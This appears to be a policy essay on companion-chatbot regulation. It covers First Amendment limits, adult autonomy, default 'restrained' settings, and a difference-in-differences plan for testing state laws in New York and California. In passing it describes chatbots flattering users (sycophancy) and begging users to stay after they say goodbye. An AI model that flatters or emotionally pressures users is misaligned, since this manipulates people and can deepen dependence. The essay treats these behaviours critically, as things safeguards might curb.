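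Courts are more lenient towards laws that require companies to disclose plain facts, so a requirement to tell users that a chatbot is an AI would probably survive a challenge. In 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring pornographic websites to verify ages. That ruling helps states defend age checks for sexual material, but it is harder to defend requiring adults to pass one before discussing a divorce with a chatbot. The safeguards that are easiest to defend in court aren't the ones with the best evidence. Limits on simulated emotion have more experimental support than repeated notices, but they are more exposed to a First Amendment challenge.

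### How far to protect adults from their own choices

Ambrose argues that removing sycophancy would take away much of what people come to chatbots for, and cites Cheng's finding that people prefer flattering models. That preference doesn't show that flattery is good for them, but adults are entitled to choose things that are bad for them. Someone who knows that a chatbot flatters him and still wants it to has a strong claim to keep it that way. Some users also deal with the problem themselves. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (2026) describes people who chose to stop using AI after recognising that it was affecting their mental health or daily lives.

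Some protections increase adults' control. A rule against chatbots begging users to stay after they say goodbye, for example, protects a decision they have already made and removes nothing they asked for. But a ban on romantic companions would deny adults something they did ask for, and the trials so far don't show enough harm to the average adult to justify it.

As a compromise, a law could require chatbots to be restrained by default but let users change the setting. This would replace a choice that companies already make for everyone who never opens the settings. ChatGPT already lets people choose between personalities such as "candid" and "quirky". A restrained default would do little for someone in the middle of a delusion, who might well choose the most agreeable setting, so crisis protections should stay on whatever the user selects.

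### How to test the laws fairly

The new laws start at different times, which gives researchers a chance to measure their effects. New York's restrictions for minors begin in January 2027 and California's main duties in July, while many states have no such rules. Researchers could compare how teenagers' outcomes change in each group of states:

effect = (change where the law has started) − (change where it has not)

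If the share of teenagers with high dependence scores falls from 6% to 5% in New York and rises from 6% to 6.5% in similar states, the estimated effect is a fall of 1.5 percentage points. This assumes that the share in New York would otherwise have risen by half a point too. The 988 study checked this kind of assumption by also looking at people over 65, who are less likely to use the line, and at England, which had no comparable line. For a law that protects minors, adults with verified ages in the same state could provide a similar check.

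Researchers should publish which outcomes they will measure, and how, before they see the results. They also need a survey from before each law takes effect, which in New York means December 2026.

| Safeguard | Outcomes to fix in advance | Data operators would have to release |
|---|---|---|
| Reminders | Loneliness and dependence, especially among isolated users | Reminders shown, and whether users then left |
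| Time limits | Sleep, and total time on all chatbots | Time and frequency of use by age group |
| Crisis referrals | Contacts with helplines, and hospital visits for self-harm | Referrals shown, followed and refused |
| Limits on memory and emotion | Dependence, time with friends, and distress at the change | The date and content of each product change |
| Age checks | Minors given the adult version, and adults refused it | Estimated error rates, appeals and identity data kept |

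Suicides are too rare to be the main outcome in a study of a single state. A state with 500,000 teenagers and a rate of 6 per 100,000 would average 30 suicides a year, and chance alone could produce anything from 19 to 41. Hospital visits for self-harm are much more common, so a change would show up sooner.

Comparing states won't work if an operator changes its chatbot nationwide, because teenagers in every state would get the safeguard at the same time. Researchers could instead compare operators that made the change at different times. They could also test individual safeguards in states that don't require them, for example by randomly assigning whether consenting users see reminders. Minors would also need a parent's permission, and no experiment should withhold crisis referrals.

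California's yearly reports on crisis referrals are too infrequent to show whether the safeguards work. Operators would need to release monthly totals by state and age group, and independent researchers would need to check them. Legislators should require the release before anyone knows whether the results will embarrass the companies or the law's sponsors. The study plan should also define in advance how small an effect would count as failure. Otherwise, opponents could use an inconclusive study to abolish a safeguard that works.
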